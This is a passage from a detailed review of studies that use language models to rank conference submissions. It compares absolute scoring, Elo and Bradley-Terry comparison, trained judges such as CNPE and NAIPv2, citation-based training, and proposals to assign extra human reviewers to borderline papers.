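The results above all come from GPT-4o-mini. Huang and Zhou repeated the five procedures on the 232 papers with Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model from 2025. The table gives each procedure's correlation (rho) with the human scores.

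| Procedure | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.3-70B | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute scoring | 0.422 | -0.004 | 0.194 |
| Scoring with reference papers | 0.369 | 0.079 | 0.024 |
| Group rating, original groups | 0.101 | 0.092 | 0.338 |
| Elo | 0.410 | 0.042 | 0.035 |
| Swiss system | 0.080 | 0.140 | 0.068 |

The best procedure differed by model. The Swiss system did worst with GPT-4o-mini and best with Llama. With 232 papers, however, the margin of error is about 0.13, and most of Llama's results can't be distinguished from zero. Even with matched thresholds, kappa was highest with absolute scoring for GPT-4o-mini (0.336), reference papers for Llama (0.101) and group rating for GPT-OSS-120B (0.160).

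The group ratings in the table come from a flawed first version, in which each group contained five papers of nearly equal quality. When Huang and Zhou formed the groups at random, GPT-4o-mini's rho rose to between 0.278 and 0.343 in single runs and to 0.388 when the runs were averaged. They didn't repeat this with the other models, so GPT-OSS-120B might do even better with random groups.

Epstein and colleagues argue that comparisons should survive a change of model better than scores, provided the model's preferences are reasonably consistent, because comparisons don't depend on how the model uses a scale. Elo's drop from 0.410 to 0.042 and 0.035 is a reason not to rely on this. Removing the scale only protects a ranking from differences in where models place papers on it, which doesn't help if the new model prefers the wrong papers.

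GPT-OSS-120B's poor Elo result may instead be due to a limit on output length. Huang and Zhou allowed 200 tokens for each comparison, although the model had failed to finish a single usable group rating with 500. They raised the limit for group rating but not for comparisons. If many comparisons were also cut off before the verdict and the program counted them as ties, that would explain why the model's Elo ratings were so close together, with 75% of papers within one point of each other on the ten-point scale. This can't be checked because the individual verdicts no longer exist.

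Huang and Zhou conclude that the choice of model matters at least as much as the choice of procedure. The average range in rho was 0.293 between models and 0.267 between procedures, a difference they acknowledge is small. The two open models also received shortened prompts for every procedure except absolute scoring, so wording could account for some of the difference.

All three models are old by late-2026 standards, and newer ones can do better with absolute scores. *Style over Substance?* (2026) had models score 504 submissions to ICLR 2026 one at a time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached an AUC of 0.71 against the real decisions. GPT-4o-mini's AUC on the full ICLR 2025 set would be about 0.59, estimated from the decisions it matched and assuming its scores follow bell curves. The samples and conferences differ, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

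*Style over Substance?* also recalibrated the scores by fitting a curve that converts each one into a probability of acceptance, then tested the curve on papers left out of the fit. Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all predicted decisions better than a forecast that gave every paper the same probability. That baseline is easier to beat than rejecting every paper, because a model gets credit for giving one paper a 40% chance and another 20%, even though it would reject both.

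### Citations as a second target

Huang and Zhou also compared the scores with citations collected in August 2026. They could use only 126 of the 232 papers, because the others had no matching record in the citation database, no citations, an incomplete set of scores or no DOI, the permanent identifier needed to search for dated citations. The table gives the rho between each method's scores and the citation counts. The first column also includes 18 withdrawn papers.

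| Score | All 126 papers | 74 accepted | 34 rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 0.568 | 0.430 | 0.408 |
| Group rating | 0.380 | 0.330 | 0.420 |
| Elo | 0.308 | 0.101 | 0.410 |
| Absolute scoring | 0.238 | 0.084 | 0.120 |
| Swiss system | 0.165 | -0.019 | 0.399 |
| Scoring with reference papers | 0.052 | -0.082 | -0.033 |

Human scores predicted citations best. Among the model's procedures, only group rating had a statistically significant correlation with citations within the accepted papers. The others could help separate likely acceptances from likely rejections but did not clearly identify which accepted papers would become influential.

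Huang and Zhou tested whether the methods predict citations merely because they agree with reviewers, by removing the part of each correlation that the mean reviewer score could account for. Elo's correlation fell from 0.308 to 0.140 and absolute scoring's from 0.238 to 0.090, and neither remaining correlation is statistically significant. Group rating kept most of its correlation, at 0.304. It may therefore measure something about future influence that reviewers' scores don't reflect, perhaps because an unusually useful paper stands out when seen alongside others.

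That lead over the other procedures comes partly from averaging, since the group ratings are the mean of three runs and the other ratings come from one run. Averaging raised group rating's rho with human scores from about 0.305 to 0.388. If averaging helped equally with citations, a single run would have reached about 0.30, no better than Elo. Huang and Zhou call the result a direction worth testing rather than an established effect.

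Citation results can be fragile, as an earlier version of this test shows. In March 2026, Huang and Zhou used a different database, found correlations of 0.189 for human reviewers and 0.201 for Elo, and concluded that Elo was as good as people. That database listed 57% of the papers as uncited, compared with 8% when they collected the citations again and counted only those up to the same date. Huang and Zhou withdrew their conclusion because the database had not yet indexed many recent citations.

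### Why Zhang and colleagues found the opposite

Zhang and colleagues found that papers chosen by comparison had far more citations than those chosen by scoring. Huang and Zhou found no advantage in comparison after matching the thresholds. Both teams used GPT-4o-mini on ICLR submissions, but their studies differed in many other ways.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Huang and Zhou, full set |
|---|---|---|
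| Conference | ICLR 2024 | ICLR 2025 |
| Text in each comparison | Title, abstract, captions and main text | Title and abstract |
| Comparisons per paper | About 840 | 25 |
| Rule for ranking | Bradley-Terry | Elo |
| Absolute score | One rating merged from three reviews | Mean of three ratings |
| Main measure of success | Citations | Reviewer scores and decisions |

Giving the model the main text could help comparison more than absolute scoring if details such as experimental results are easier to judge side by side. Huang and Zhou's summaries, which also gave the model material from the body of the paper, are weak evidence against this, because they harmed Elo about as much as they harmed absolute scoring. But a short summary is a poor substitute for the full paper, so the explanation remains possible.

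The difference between 25 and 840 comparisons probably explains less than its size suggests. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, most of the rise in mean citations had occurred by about 28 comparisons per paper. It matters more that the tournament used about 105 times as many calls as absolute scoring. When Huang and Zhou gave both methods five calls per paper, absolute scoring performed better.

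Using Elo instead of a Bradley-Terry fit can't explain a large difference in citations, because it loses only about as much information as dropping three of the 25 comparisons per paper.

The measure of success could explain more. In Huang and Zhou's citation test, Elo beat absolute scoring by 0.308 to 0.238, as in Zhang and colleagues' result. But Elo also beat absolute scoring on reviewer scores for the same 126 papers (0.353 to 0.293), though not for all 232. The choice of papers may therefore have favoured Elo on both measures, and with so few papers both gaps could be chance.

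Zhang and colleagues argue that a good alternative to peer review should correlate with its results without fully reproducing them, so they might not see weak agreement with reviewers as a failure. A ranking that favors popular topics could do well on citations and badly on reviewer scores, so both teams could be right about their own measure. This would explain the disagreement only if GPT-4o-mini favored popular topics more when comparing papers than when scoring them, which neither team tested.

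The most important difference seems to be how the studies treated absolute scores. Zhang and colleagues' merged ratings were mostly 6 or 7, so they could hardly distinguish the best third of submissions from the rest. Huang and Zhou averaged three ratings, which allowed values such as 7.33 and 7.67, and then moved the threshold to where those values differed. Zhang and colleagues used a matched threshold for their ranking from the start, but they say only that acceptance under absolute scoring depended on the rating. If they used a fixed threshold that let in too many papers, the extra papers would have lowered the citation average, and part of the gap would come from the same problem with threshold placement that Huang and Zhou found.

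The two teams' results agree with reviewers to a similar degree. Zhang and colleagues' ranking had a rho of 0.24 with reviewer scores at ICLR 2024 and a kappa of 0.14 with the decisions. Huang and Zhou's absolute scores had a rho of 0.204 and a kappa of 0.118 at ICLR 2025, using three calls per paper instead of about 420. The conferences and the treatment of withdrawn papers differ, but the much larger tournament has no obvious lead. Huang and Zhou could test the citation result directly without new model calls, because they still have absolute scores and Elo ratings for all 11,513 papers. They would only need to collect citations for the full set and compare the papers each method ranks highest.

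## Training models to compare papers

Zhang and colleagues, and Huang and Zhou, used language models with no special training in judging papers. In March 2026, Zheng and colleagues published CNPE (Comparison-Native framework for Paper Evaluation). They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to compare papers, using the scores ICLR reviewers had given to earlier submissions. CNPE did much better than untrained models, but it ordered papers only about as well as the best model trained to give absolute scores.

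### How CNPE learns to compare

CNPE first chooses pairs of papers for training, some at random and some because the papers are similar, as it does when ranking papers. For the similar pairs, the program adds the two papers' ranks on each other's lists of 25 similar papers, subtracts the sum from 50, and gives priority to pairs with high values. Two papers that are third on each other's lists get a value of 44, while a pair ranked third and twentieth gets 27. The program drops any pair whose mean reviewer scores differ by less than 1.5 points, since other reviewers might easily have ordered those papers the other way. It uses each paper only once.

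In the second step, Qwen3-235B, a model more than 30 times as large as CNPE, writes comparisons of about 200 words based on papers' titles and abstracts. Supervised fine-tuning then trains CNPE to produce similar text.

The third step is reinforcement learning. CNPE writes eight comparisons of the same pair, and each gets 5 points if it picks the paper with the higher mean reviewer score and 0 if it doesn't. The program then subtracts the average of the eight rewards from each one. If six comparisons are right, the average is 3.75, so each right one gets +1.25 and each wrong one gets −3.75. Training makes comparisons with positive values more likely and those with negative values less likely. When all eight are right or all are wrong, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from the pair. The reward depends only on the verdict, so a correct choice with bad reasoning still gets all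 5 points.

CNPE ranks a new set of papers by comparing 5% of the possible pairs, using their titles and abstracts, and fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the results. It then accepts the top 31.4%, the average acceptance rate at ICLR in 2023 and 2024.

Zheng and colleagues tested the contribution of each step on 634 submissions to ICLR 2025.

| Training | Rho | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.084 | 0.053 |
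| Reinforcement learning only | 0.287 | 0.148 |
| Written comparisons only | 0.327 | 0.192 |
| Both, random pairs only | 0.353 | 0.221 |
| Both, similar pairs only | 0.360 | 0.258 |
| Both, with both kinds of pair | 0.409 | 0.346 |

The rise from 0.084 overstates how much CNPE learned about paper quality, because part of it comes from correcting the untrained model's strong position bias. Training on the written comparisons alone produces most of the gain, although it teaches the model to imitate another language model rather than reviewers.

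A rho of 0.409 is about half the limit of 0.815 that Huang and Zhou calculated for ICLR 2025 from the noise in reviewers' scores. It is fairly close to the 0.445 they found for a single human reviewer, who had the slightly harder task of matching an average of fewer reviews.

### Where the 21.8% comes from

Zheng and colleagues report that CNPE outperforms DeepReview-14B by 21.8% on average. DeepReview-14B, an absolute scorer that Zhu and colleagues trained in 2025, reads the full paper, looks up related work and writes a long review before giving a score. The comparison is fair in terms of data, because CNPE's training papers are a subset of DeepReview's and both were tested on the same 634 submissions.

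| Measure | CNPE | DeepReview-14B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of decisions | 0.719 | 0.685 | 0.952 |
| F1 | 0.673 | 0.625 | 0.929 |
| AUC | 0.741 | 0.662 | 0.894 |
| Kappa | 0.346 | 0.251 | 0.725 |
| Rho | 0.409 | 0.401 | 0.981 |
| Pairwise accuracy | 0.645 | 0.642 | 0.996 |
| Top-20 precision (MAP@20) | 0.708 | 0.148 | 0.209 |
| Top-20 ranking quality (NDCG@20) | 0.815 | 0.720 | 0.884 |

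F1 combines how well the model identifies accepted papers and rejected ones into a single score. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that the final ranking puts in the same order as the reviewers' mean scores.

Across the eight ratios in the last column, DeepReview-14B averages 0.821 of CNPE's results. Dividing 1 by 0.821 gives 1.218, which is the 21.8% improvement. Without top-20 precision, the average rises to 0.909 and the improvement falls to 10.1%. CNPE leads by 2% or less on rho and pairwise accuracy, the two measures of the whole ranking. With 634 papers, each rho has a margin of error of about 0.07, so a gap of 0.008 is too small to show a real difference.

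Top-20 precision is an unstable measure. It ranged from 0.39 to 0.71 in the test of aggregation rules. GLM-4.5-Air, an untrained model in the same study, rose from 0.35 to 0.56 when it read abstracts instead of full papers, although its rho fell from 0.30 to 0.21. Still, a random order would score about 0.14, so the 20 papers that DeepReview-14B ranked highest were hardly better than a random selection. That would matter to a conference looking for award candidates, if the result held up on other samples.

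CNPE also has a clear lead in AUC, even though the two rhos are almost equal. It correctly orders 74% of the pairs of one accepted and one rejected paper, against 66% for DeepReview-14B. Since the rhos are so close, DeepReview-14B must do better on the remaining pairs, where both papers were accepted or both rejected. By a rough calculation, it gets about 63% of those right and CNPE about 57%. CNPE's training may explain this, since it used pairs of papers whose scores differ by 1.5 points or more, and such papers often fall on opposite sides of the acceptance line.

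Only the comparison methods, including CNPE, had a fixed acceptance quota, but this makes little difference here. The published accuracy figures imply that ICLR had accepted 197 of the 634 papers, CNPE accepted 199 and DeepReview-14B accepted 185. CNPE picked 109 of the papers ICLR had accepted, and DeepReview-14B picked 91. Letting DeepReview-14B accept 14 more papers to match CNPE would barely change its kappa. CNPE made 22 more correct decisions than DeepReview-14B, which suggests that it is more accurate but could be chance. Rejecting every paper would have been right 68.9% of the time, slightly more often than DeepReview-14B and three percentage points less often than CNPE.

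The test can't isolate the effect of comparing papers, because the two systems start from different models and read different amounts of text. CNPE is at a disadvantage in size, with half as many parameters, and a version of DeepReview as small as CNPE reached a rho of only 0.297. But CNPE ranks each paper by comparing it with about 32 others, and averaging several runs of DeepReview might have improved its scores too.

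### Other conferences and the cost

CNPE's ranking also partly agreed with acceptance decisions on 500 papers from each of five conferences that it hadn't trained on. The published test statistics correspond to AUCs of 0.69 at ICML 2025 and 0.66 at NeurIPS 2025 for separating accepted from rejected papers. These figures are uncertain because, based on the same statistics, the samples appear to have contained only 28 and 20 rejected papers. The rejected papers in the NeurIPS sample may also be atypical, because NeurIPS publishes a rejected paper's reviews only if its authors agree.

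CNPE was also tested on separating main-track papers from Findings papers at three 2025 language-processing conferences. Its AUC was 0.55 at ACL, 0.59 at NAACL and 0.61 at EMNLP. Zheng and colleagues point out that the difference in quality between these groups should be smaller, since Findings papers have also passed review.

CNPE used 1.5 times as many tokens as DeepReview-14B to judge the 634 papers, but Zheng and colleagues estimate that it needed only 7% as much computation, because each comparison is short. Their estimate assumes that computation grows with the square of the text's length. In models of this size, most computation grows in direct proportion to length, so the true saving is probably much smaller.

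CNPE's token use relative to DeepReview-14B also rises with the number of papers. Comparing 5% of all pairs among the 11,603 submissions to ICLR 2025 would take about 28 times as many tokens as reviewing the submissions with DeepReview-14B. A conference could compare a smaller share of pairs, but Zheng and colleagues haven't tested CNPE on a set that large.

### The same test without training

Zheng and colleagues also ran three models that had not been trained to compare papers on the 634 papers: GPT-OSS-120B, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Zhipu's GLM-4.5-Air. All three date from 2025, and none was its developer's strongest model. With these models, neither Zhang and colleagues' pairwise method nor The AI Scientist's absolute-scoring reviewer consistently ordered the papers better than the other.

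Decisions seem to favour comparison more clearly, but here the quota matters a great deal.

| Model | Method | Papers accepted | AUC | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | Absolute scoring | 59 | 0.645 | 0.125 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Pairwise comparison | 199 | 0.613 | 0.170 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Absolute scoring | 299 | 0.570 | 0.104 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Pairwise comparison | 199 | 0.605 | 0.126 |
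| GLM-4.5-Air | Absolute scoring | 570 | 0.591 | 0.048 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | Pairwise comparison | 199 | 0.633 | 0.126 |

The numbers of accepted papers are calculated from the published accuracy figures. Comparison has a higher kappa than The AI Scientist's reviewer with all three models, but its quota made it accept almost exactly the right number of papers each time, while the reviewer accepted between 9% and 90% of them. With GPT-OSS-120B, the reviewer separated accepted from rejected papers slightly better than comparison did, and it would probably have had a similar kappa with a quota of 199 papers.

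GPT-OSS-120B's rho of 0.264 for pairwise comparison is much higher than the 0.035 it reached in Huang and Zhou's Elo tournament on 232 papers from the same conference, even though their papers were further apart in quality. The methods differ in several ways, but the contrast makes it more likely that a tight limit on output length caused the tournament's low rho.

The comparison between CNPE and these models isn't quite even either, since the models read full papers when comparing them, while CNPE reads only titles and abstracts. When GLM-4.5-Air was given only titles and abstracts, its rho was 0.21, about half of CNPE's. Training made a much bigger difference than the choice between comparing and scoring. DeepReview-14B, trained to score, and CNPE, trained to compare, both reached about 0.40, and no untrained model got above 0.31 with either method.

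### Learning from pairs, scoring papers alone

A model can learn from comparisons without making any when it judges new papers. Hoepner and colleagues' small predictor already worked this way. The idea follows from the Bradley-Terry model. In a tournament, each paper's value β is a separate number, so a new paper has no value until it has met others. The hybrid method replaces β with a score s(x) that a neural network calculates from the paper's text x. The chance p that paper a beats paper b is then:

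p = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(a) − s(b)))

Training looks for the network weights that make the reviewers' preferences most likely. Maximising a likelihood is the same as minimising its negative logarithm, which gives the loss for one pair:

loss = −[ y · log p + (1 − y) · log(1 − p) ]

Here y is 1 if reviewers preferred a and 0 if they preferred b. If they preferred a, the loss simplifies to log(1 + e^−(s(a) − s(b))), which shrinks as a's score rises above b's.

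Suppose the network scores paper a at 0.5 and paper b at 0.2. Then p is 0.574, and the loss is 0.55 if reviewers preferred a and 0.85 if they preferred b. The slope of the loss with respect to a's score is p − y, which is −0.43 in the first case and 0.57 in the second. Training therefore pushes a's score up in the first case and down in the second, and pushes b's score equally hard the other way. These pushes follow the Elo rule, but an Elo update changes only two ratings, while training changes the network's weights and so shifts the scores of other papers with similar text, including papers nobody has compared.

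After training, the network reads one paper and returns one score, so ranking 10,000 papers takes 10,000 readings rather than hundreds of thousands of comparisons. As with Bradley-Terry values, a conference would have to set the acceptance threshold separately.

Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *NAIPv2*, applied this method to the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, an open model from Meta. They trained it on 10,000 pairs from 23,247 ICLR submissions and tested it on 1,029 submissions to ICLR 2025, using only titles and abstracts. Both papers in a training pair came from the same year and field. Training began mostly with pairs that reviewers had scored very differently and gradually moved to pairs with closer scores.

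Zhao and colleagues also weighted reviews by each reviewer's stated confidence. They treated a review as a noisy measurement of the paper's quality, with less noise when the reviewer was more confident. Their formula gives a reviewer with the highest confidence about 18 times as much weight as one with the lowest. The resulting labels gave an AUC of 0.782, compared with 0.753 for plain averages of the reviewers' scores.

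### Comparing in training but not in use

The most informative test in the study compares three designs.

| Design | Learns from | Judges new papers | Rho | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prediction of scores | Single papers | Alone | 0.237 | 0.633 |
| Both papers in one input | Pairs | In pairs | 0.351 | 0.720 |
| NAIPv2 | Pairs | Alone | 0.432 | 0.782 |

Learning from pairs helped a great deal, but the model that read two papers side by side did worse than the one that scored each separately. The advantage of comparisons can therefore come entirely from the training. Reading papers side by side may still help a model that writes out its comparison, as CNPE does, since the side-by-side model gave its verdict without any reasoning.

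Zhao and colleagues attribute the gain to differences in reviewers' scoring habits between fields and years. A 6 in one field may mean the same as a 5 in another, and comparing papers only within a field avoids this problem. These differences can explain only part of the gain, because rho was still 0.400 when they formed pairs without regard to field or year, compared with 0.237 for direct prediction.

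Another possibility is that learning which paper is better is easier than learning by how much. When Zhao and colleagues trained the model to match the size of the gap between two papers' scores, rho fell to 0.288. But rho also fell, to 0.293, when they kept the yes-or-no labels and penalised errors by their square instead of their logarithm, so some of the advantage seems to depend on the loss function.

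The results for NAIPv2 may also be somewhat too high. AUC was 0.752, 0.782, 0.753, 0.770 and 0.761 as the smallest allowed gap between paired papers rose from 0 to 0.2 in steps of 0.05. A real effect would probably change more smoothly, so chance seems to shift these figures by 0.02 or 0.03. The headline result uses the setting with the highest AUC. Zhao and colleagues tuned the model on separate papers, but a new test could easily give an AUC nearer 0.76.

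NAIPv2's rho of 0.432 is slightly higher than CNPE's 0.409, but the two systems judged different samples of ICLR 2025 papers. Zhao and colleagues copied their figure of 0.408 for DeepReview-14B from Zhu and colleagues, so it also comes from a different test set. NAIPv2's accuracy of 70.6% on accept and reject decisions is even harder to compare, because it uses the threshold that gave the best F1 score.

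Zhao and colleagues tried giving the model more of each paper, and every addition made its ranking worse. Rho fell to 0.321 with the introduction and to 0.395 with the conclusion. They conclude that abstracts already contain enough information. But a model trained on only 10,000 pairs may be unable to pick out the useful parts of a longer text.

NAIPv2's clearest advantage is speed. Training took about an hour on four graphics cards. On a single consumer card, the model scores about ten papers a second, while DeepReview-14B takes up to three minutes per paper. At those rates, NAIPv2 could score all 11,603 submissions to ICLR 2025 in about 20 minutes, while DeepReview-14B might take 24 days.

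The study also tested GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, without training it for the task. The model scored abstracts from 0 to 1 with two decimal places. With two prompts, rho was 0.315 and 0.278 for absolute scoring, and 0.297 and 0.316 for comparison. Changing the prompt's wording affected rho about as much as changing the method.

### Learning from citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used citations instead of reviewer scores as the training target. They trained judges to predict which of two papers would be cited more, using 696,758 pairs formed from 2.1 million papers in computer science, physics, mathematics and other fields. The papers in a pair came from the same field and period, but one had many more citations. The judge reads both titles, abstracts and publication dates, writes out its reasoning and picks one paper. As in CNPE's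 last stage, reinforcement learning rewards the judge for correct choices, but without first training it to copy another model's comparisons.

The test counts a choice as correct only if the judge makes it with the papers shown in both orders. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, two of the strongest models of late 2025, scored 75.7% and 72.7% without training for this task.

| Judge | Untrained | Trained | Untrained, 2025 papers | Trained, 2025 papers |
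|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7.0% | 72.1% | 9.9% | 65.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 62.2% | 83.7% | 62.3% | 74.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 60.3% | 75.3% | 68.3% | 74.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 66.3% | 80.6% | 71.6% | 78.2% |

The large gain for the smallest model is mostly a gain in consistency. The untrained model scored 7%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so it must usually have picked the same position regardless of which paper was there. Consistency could also explain part of the gains for larger models. The untrained Qwen3-30B is right in both orders for 66.3% of pairs, so it could be right in anywhere from 66% to 83% of single comparisons. For the trained version, the range is 81% to 90%.

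Training helped less with papers from 2025, which were newer than anything in the training data. Qwen3-30B gained 14.3 points on papers from the training period but only 6.6 on the newer ones. The judge may have learned which subjects were popular up to 2024, and that knowledge goes out of date quickly. In one example from Tong and colleagues, the 30B judge correctly favours a paper on an optimisation algorithm because such algorithms stay useful for longer than methods of preparing data. This is a sensible way to predict citations, but it is weak evidence of the paper's quality.

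Pairing papers within a field reduces the advantage of popular subjects, but the fields are broad, and Tong and colleagues acknowledge that finer categories might give better pairs. They also trained judges on computer science alone. One of them, Qwen3-30B, improved by 6.4 points on physics but got 6.6 points worse on mathematics.

Tong and colleagues suggest using a judge trained on citations to improve a model that proposes research ideas. For each starting paper, the model writes several ideas, the judge compares every pair, and each idea's reward is its share of wins. A panel of GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro preferred the 30B model's ideas after training to its ideas before training in 81.5% of cases. The figure was 73.0% when an untrained Qwen3-4B supplied the rewards, so training the judge on citations added only 8.5 percentage points. The panel may share the judge's preferences,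 and nobody has carried out the ideas.

### Reviews or citations as the target

CNPE and NAIPv2 learn to predict ICLR reviewers' judgments, while the judges trained by Tong and colleagues learn to predict researchers' citation decisions. Zhao and colleagues offer some evidence of how much these targets differ, because their earlier model, NAIPv1, learned to predict citation impact. The table gives each model's rho with both targets.

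| Model | Trained on | Reviewer scores | Citation impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIPv1 | Citation impact | 0.183 | 0.459 |
| NAIPv2 | Reviewer scores | 0.432 | 0.279 |

Each model does much better on the target it was trained to predict. The training methods also differ, since NAIPv1 was trained on single papers, but that can't explain why NAIPv1 predicts citations better.

Tong and colleagues found more overlap between citations and reviewer scores. Training Qwen3-30B on citations raised its agreement with reviewer scores from 76.8% to 87.7% on 611 pairs of ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2026. These pairs must be unusually easy, since a perfect judge would match reviewers on only about 81% of random pairs at ICLR 2025. Many of the papers also date from the years that the training data covers, so the model may have learned from their citation counts. The result suggests that reviewers and citing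 researchers agree about papers that are far apart in quality. It doesn't show that a judge trained on citations could replace one trained on reviews for close decisions near the acceptance threshold.

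## Using model judgements to direct human reviewing

No judge described so far is accurate enough to decide which papers a conference accepts. A model's judgement might still help people decide where to put their effort, and two proposals from 2026 take this approach. Epstein and colleagues would use pairwise comparison to find papers near the acceptance line and give them an extra reviewer, which requires only a rough ordering of the papers. An ICML 2026 position paper, *Position: Peer Review Should Be Calibrated via LLM Scoring*, proposes using absolute scores to check whether reviewers' ratings match their written reasons. This requires scores that fall in the right place on the scale, and models have done worst at that.

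### An extra reviewer for borderline papers

Conferences set a minimum number of reviews per paper, often three, and usually have some reviewing capacity left over. Epstein and colleagues cite averages of 3.86 reviews per paper at ICLR 2024 and 4.47 at NeurIPS 2024. The extra reviews mostly go wherever reviewers' workloads and expertise allow. Epstein and colleagues argue that these reviews would do more good on papers near the acceptance line, where one more opinion is most likely to change the decision.

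Those papers are hard to identify before anyone has read them. Some conferences review in two phases and add reviewers once the first reviews are in, but that takes time. A language model could rank the submissions while reviewers are choosing which papers they would like to review, so the schedule would stay the same.

Epstein and colleagues tested the idea on a random sample of 1,000 submissions to ICLR 2025, of which the conference had accepted 366. In each round, they paired all the papers at random. GPT-5-mini read up to ten pages of each paper in a pair and chose the better one. The 40 rounds produced 20,000 comparisons and cost about $120. The researchers then fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the results to rank the papers. The costs given below for shorter runs assume that every round costs the same.

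| Comparisons per paper | 5 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC against decisions | 0.652 | 0.686 | 0.701 | 0.705 | 0.708 |
| Approximate cost | $15 | $30 | $60 | $90 | $120 |

Ten comparisons per paper already give most of the benefit. But AUC covers the whole ranking, and this job depends on the middle.

To test that, Epstein and colleagues sorted the papers by ICLR's decision and then by mean reviewer score, and took the 30% centred on the acceptance line as the real borderline group. They took the papers in the same positions in the model's ranking as the predicted group. Each group had 300 papers, and about 123 (41%) were in both, compared with 90 (30%) expected by chance. The other extra reviews, about 177, would have gone to papers outside the real borderline group.

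Even the 41% overlap may be slightly high by chance. If the model's ranking and the human order both follow bell curves, an AUC of 0.708 would normally give an overlap of about 35%, which is at the bottom of the 95% confidence interval. A similar calculation, based on the noise in ICLR 2025 reviews, suggests that using the first two human reviews of each paper would probably find about 55% of the group. The overlap also rose when Epstein and colleagues moved the centre of the group towards the top of the ranking, so GPT-5-mini seems better at recognising the best papers than at identifying those close to the line.

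Two smaller tests compared full papers with abstracts and different models with each other, but both were too small to support firm conclusions. In the first, which used 100 papers with a borderline group of 20, the model found about eight of the 20 from full papers and six from abstracts. In the second, which used 20 papers with a borderline group of ten, GPT-5 found about eight of the ten, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 about seven, and DeepSeek-V3 about five, which is no better than chance.

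### How many decisions would improve

Epstein and colleagues estimate the benefit over handing out the extra reviews at random:

improved decisions = (o · s − s²) · N · Δ

N is the number of submissions, s is the share that get an extra review, and o is the overlap between the predicted and real borderline groups. Δ measures how much more often an extra review changes the decision on a borderline paper than on any other paper.

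A conference with 30,000 submissions that gives extra reviews to 30% of them has 9,000 extra reviews to allocate. Using the model's ranking would send 41% of these (3,690) to borderline papers, while random allocation would send 30% (2,700). Multiplying the difference of 990 reviews by a Δ of 0.024 gives about 24 improved decisions.

Δ is the weakest part of the estimate. Epstein and colleagues fitted a curve that predicts acceptance from the mean and spread of a paper's scores. They then removed each paper's reviews one at a time and counted how often this changed the predicted decision. The predicted decision changed 2.4 percentage points more often for borderline papers than for others (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.5 points). Running the ranking on 30,000 papers would cost about $1,800 at discounted batch prices.

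| Δ | Improved decisions | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.003 (low end) | 3 | $600 |
| 0.024 (estimate) | 24 | $75 |
| 0.045 (high end) | 45 | $40 |

The uncertainty is probably greater than the interval indicates. The interval was calculated as if every removed review were independent evidence, although at least four came from each paper. It also omits the uncertainty in the overlap, which alone would move the estimate between about 12 and 36.

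More seriously, the formula counts every changed decision as an improvement, but a fourth review can also turn a correct decision into a wrong one. If single reviews are as noisy as Huang and Zhou found at ICLR 2025, a rough calculation suggests that about 61% of the changes would be for the better and 39% for the worse. The net gain would be about five decisions rather than the formula's 24, at a cost of roughly $350 per decision gained.

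Even if the model ranked papers well enough to identify the borderline group perfectly, the formula would give only 151 changed decisions among 30,000 papers, and perhaps 33 net improvements. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that removing reviews from old papers doesn't establish what adding a review would do, and say that a conference could measure the effect by assigning extra reviews at random.

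### Objections and an untested alternative

One objection is that authors would try to influence how many reviewers they get. More reviews reduce the role of luck, which helps strong papers and hurts weak ones. If the ranking were very accurate, an author with a paper just below the line might do better by making it slightly worse, so that it fell out of the borderline group and got only three reviewers. Epstein and colleagues reply that a noisy ranking has no sharp cutoff to exploit, and that authors don't know how good the other submissions are. They would also assign some extra reviews at random, so that a fourth review wouldn't reveal where a paper ranked.

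ICLR publishes past submissions, so an author could compare a draft with those, which weakens the point about other submissions. Authors can also influence the model directly, since *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* found that stylistic rewriting raised model reviewers' scores. But under this proposal the ranking changes only how many reviewers a paper gets, so authors have much less reason to cheat than if it decided acceptance.

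The same limit applies to bias. If GPT-5-mini shares GPT-4o-mini's bias against theory, it would rank borderline theory papers as clear rejections, and they would not get the extra reviewer. Epstein and colleagues answer that this affects how much scrutiny a paper gets, not the decision. That is true, but decisions on theory papers would then depend more on luck than decisions in other fields do.

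Others might prefer to give the extra reviews to the very best papers, to help choose award winners, or to weak papers whose authors need advice. Epstein and colleagues reply that committees can choose winners after the acceptance decisions, and that conferences can offer feedback and mentoring separately.

They chose comparison because it depends less on how a model uses a scale. That advantage hardly matters here, because only a paper's position in the ranking counts. Tied scores could make it unclear which papers belong in the borderline group, but averaging repeated scores could reduce ties. Each paper appeared in 40 comparisons, so the model could have scored each one about 40 times for a similar price.

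Epstein and colleagues didn't test absolute scores for this job, and they say they haven't compared their method with NAIPv2, which reads each paper only once. Scoring might well be just as good, since it at least matched comparison when Huang and Zhou gave both the same number of calls. Only a test on the same 1,000 papers would settle it.

### Checking scores against reasons

The ICML position paper addresses a different problem. Two reviewers can write much the same things about a paper but give it very different scores. In its method, a language model converts the strengths and weaknesses stated in a review into a reference score. If the reviewer's own score is far from the reference score, the conference asks the reviewer to justify the score or change it.

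Suppose a reviewer praises a paper's method and experiments, complains only about missing citations, and gives it a 3. If the model's reference score is 6, the gap of −3 triggers a query to the reviewer. If another reviewer gives a 3 but explains that the main proof fails, the reference score might also be 3, and that reviewer gets no query. A reviewer whose scores are two points below the reference on every paper is probably just harsh, which is useful for an area chair to know.

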